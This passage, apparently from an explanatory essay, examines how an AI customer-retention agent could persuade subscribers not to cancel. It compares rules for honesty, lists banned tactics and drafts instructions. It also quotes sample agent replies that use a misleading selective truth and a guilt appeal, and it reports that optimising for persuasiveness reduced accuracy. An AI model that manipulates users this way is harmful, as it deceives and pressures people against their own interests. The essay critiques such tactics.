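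The guilt appeal served the company poorly, because it gained less than one extra message per person and greatly increased the intention to quit. The curiosity hook gained the most messages and had no significant effect on the intention to quit, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The hook can also be true, because a chatbot can always generate something more to tell the user.

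The conversations were brief and with a stranger, and people may not act on intentions they form while imagining an app. Someone who had talked to the same companion for a year might respond to guilt very differently.

### What a rule could be based on

An assistant could screen a persuasion system for false claims, for manipulative techniques, or for hidden purposes.

A rule based on truth is the easiest to defend. It would forbid the false promises and invented figures that persuasive models tend to produce, apparently without making the models much less persuasive. But it would allow Anna's omission and the "one more thing" hook. The agent should also take its prices and statistics from a checked list so that it follows the rule reliably.

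Guilt appeals, false urgency and similar tactics should be banned, but banning them would not necessarily make the agent less influential. Shi and colleagues point out that risk frameworks focused on content can miss conversations that steer people politely while giving accurate, seemingly helpful answers. A list of banned techniques can also rule out honest statements. For example, a subscriber needs to know that she will lose her saved recordings if she cancels, even if the warning may frighten her.

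A rule based on disclosed purpose would require the agent to tell her that the company wants her to stay. This would give her fair warning and bring the agent closer to Breakey's exception for salespeople, but it would not remove the agent's influence or improve a bad offer. Participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still changed their views. Because all of them knew, the experiments cannot show whether disclosure reduced the effect.

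The agent needs parts of all three rules, plus a duty to mention facts that count against its own offer.

### An answer to request C

Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and has not opened the app for ten weeks. The company's figures show that few people start again after a gap that long. She asks to cancel, and the agent could send any of three replies in which every factual statement is true.

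An honest offer:

> I can cancel now, and you won't pay anything more. You haven't opened the app for ten weeks, and few people come back after that long, so cancelling may well make sense. If you expect to return, you can pause for free for three months. After that, you'd pay $10 a month again unless you cancelled. Would you like to cancel or pause?

A selective truth:

> Our annual plan is $60, or $5 a month, half of what you pay now. People on that plan meditate more often than people who pay monthly. Shall I switch you over?

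A guilt appeal:

> When you joined, you told us you wanted to be calmer with your children. Are you really going to give up on that?

The selective truth compares $5 a month with $10, but the option she asked for costs nothing. It also suggests that the annual plan makes people meditate, although keen meditators are probably more likely to choose it.

| View | Honest offer | Selective truth | Guilt appeal |
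|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation is hidden influence | Acceptable | Manipulative, because she cannot tell what the agent left out | Not manipulative, because the pressure is obvious |
| Manipulation corrupts reasoning | Acceptable | Manipulative, because it suggests a saving she would not make | Manipulative, because cancelling an unused app is no reason for guilt |
| The test is whose interests the design serves | Passes | Fails: she would probably pay $60 for nothing | Fails |
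| Build whatever the law allows | Build it | Doubtful in the EU, which bans misleading practices | Build it, and warn about the proposed EU act |
| The assistant shares responsibility | Build it | Add the missing facts or drop the offer | Leave it out |

The selective truth is the most dangerous of the three because it is pleasant, accurate and easy to mistake for good service. Labelling the agent as a salesperson would weaken Breakey's objection, but the subscriber would probably still lose $60.

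The assistant can write instructions for the agent that permit only the honest offer:

> Start by offering to cancel, and cancel as soon as the subscriber confirms. You may suggest one alternative, once. In the same message, give its full cost, the date payments start, and anything in the account records or company figures that counts against it. If you can't give all of these, don't suggest it. Take prices and statistics only from the attached list. Don't mention the subscriber's goals, feelings or family, or express feelings about them leaving. Don't hint at information you are holding back.

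Telling only selected truths violates the requirement to include the facts against the offer, and the guilt appeal violates the ban on mentioning her goals and family. The last sentence rules out the curiosity hook. A general instruction to be honest would have allowed all three.

The agent may still break its instructions, so the assistant should put an ordinary cancel button beside the chat and test the agent on invented subscribers whose records show good reasons to cancel. The company should also avoid tuning the agent to prevent as many cancellations as possible. When Hackenburg's team had open-weight models send whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive, the models became more persuasive but less accurate.

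The assistant should also ask whether the company needs the agent at all. The one-page cancellation flow for request A already offers a pause and a cheaper plan. In Hackenburg's experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, so moving the same offers into a chat would probably put more pressure on people who have already decided to leave. If the company mainly wants to answer questions about billing or saved recordings, the agent could open only when a subscriber asks for it.
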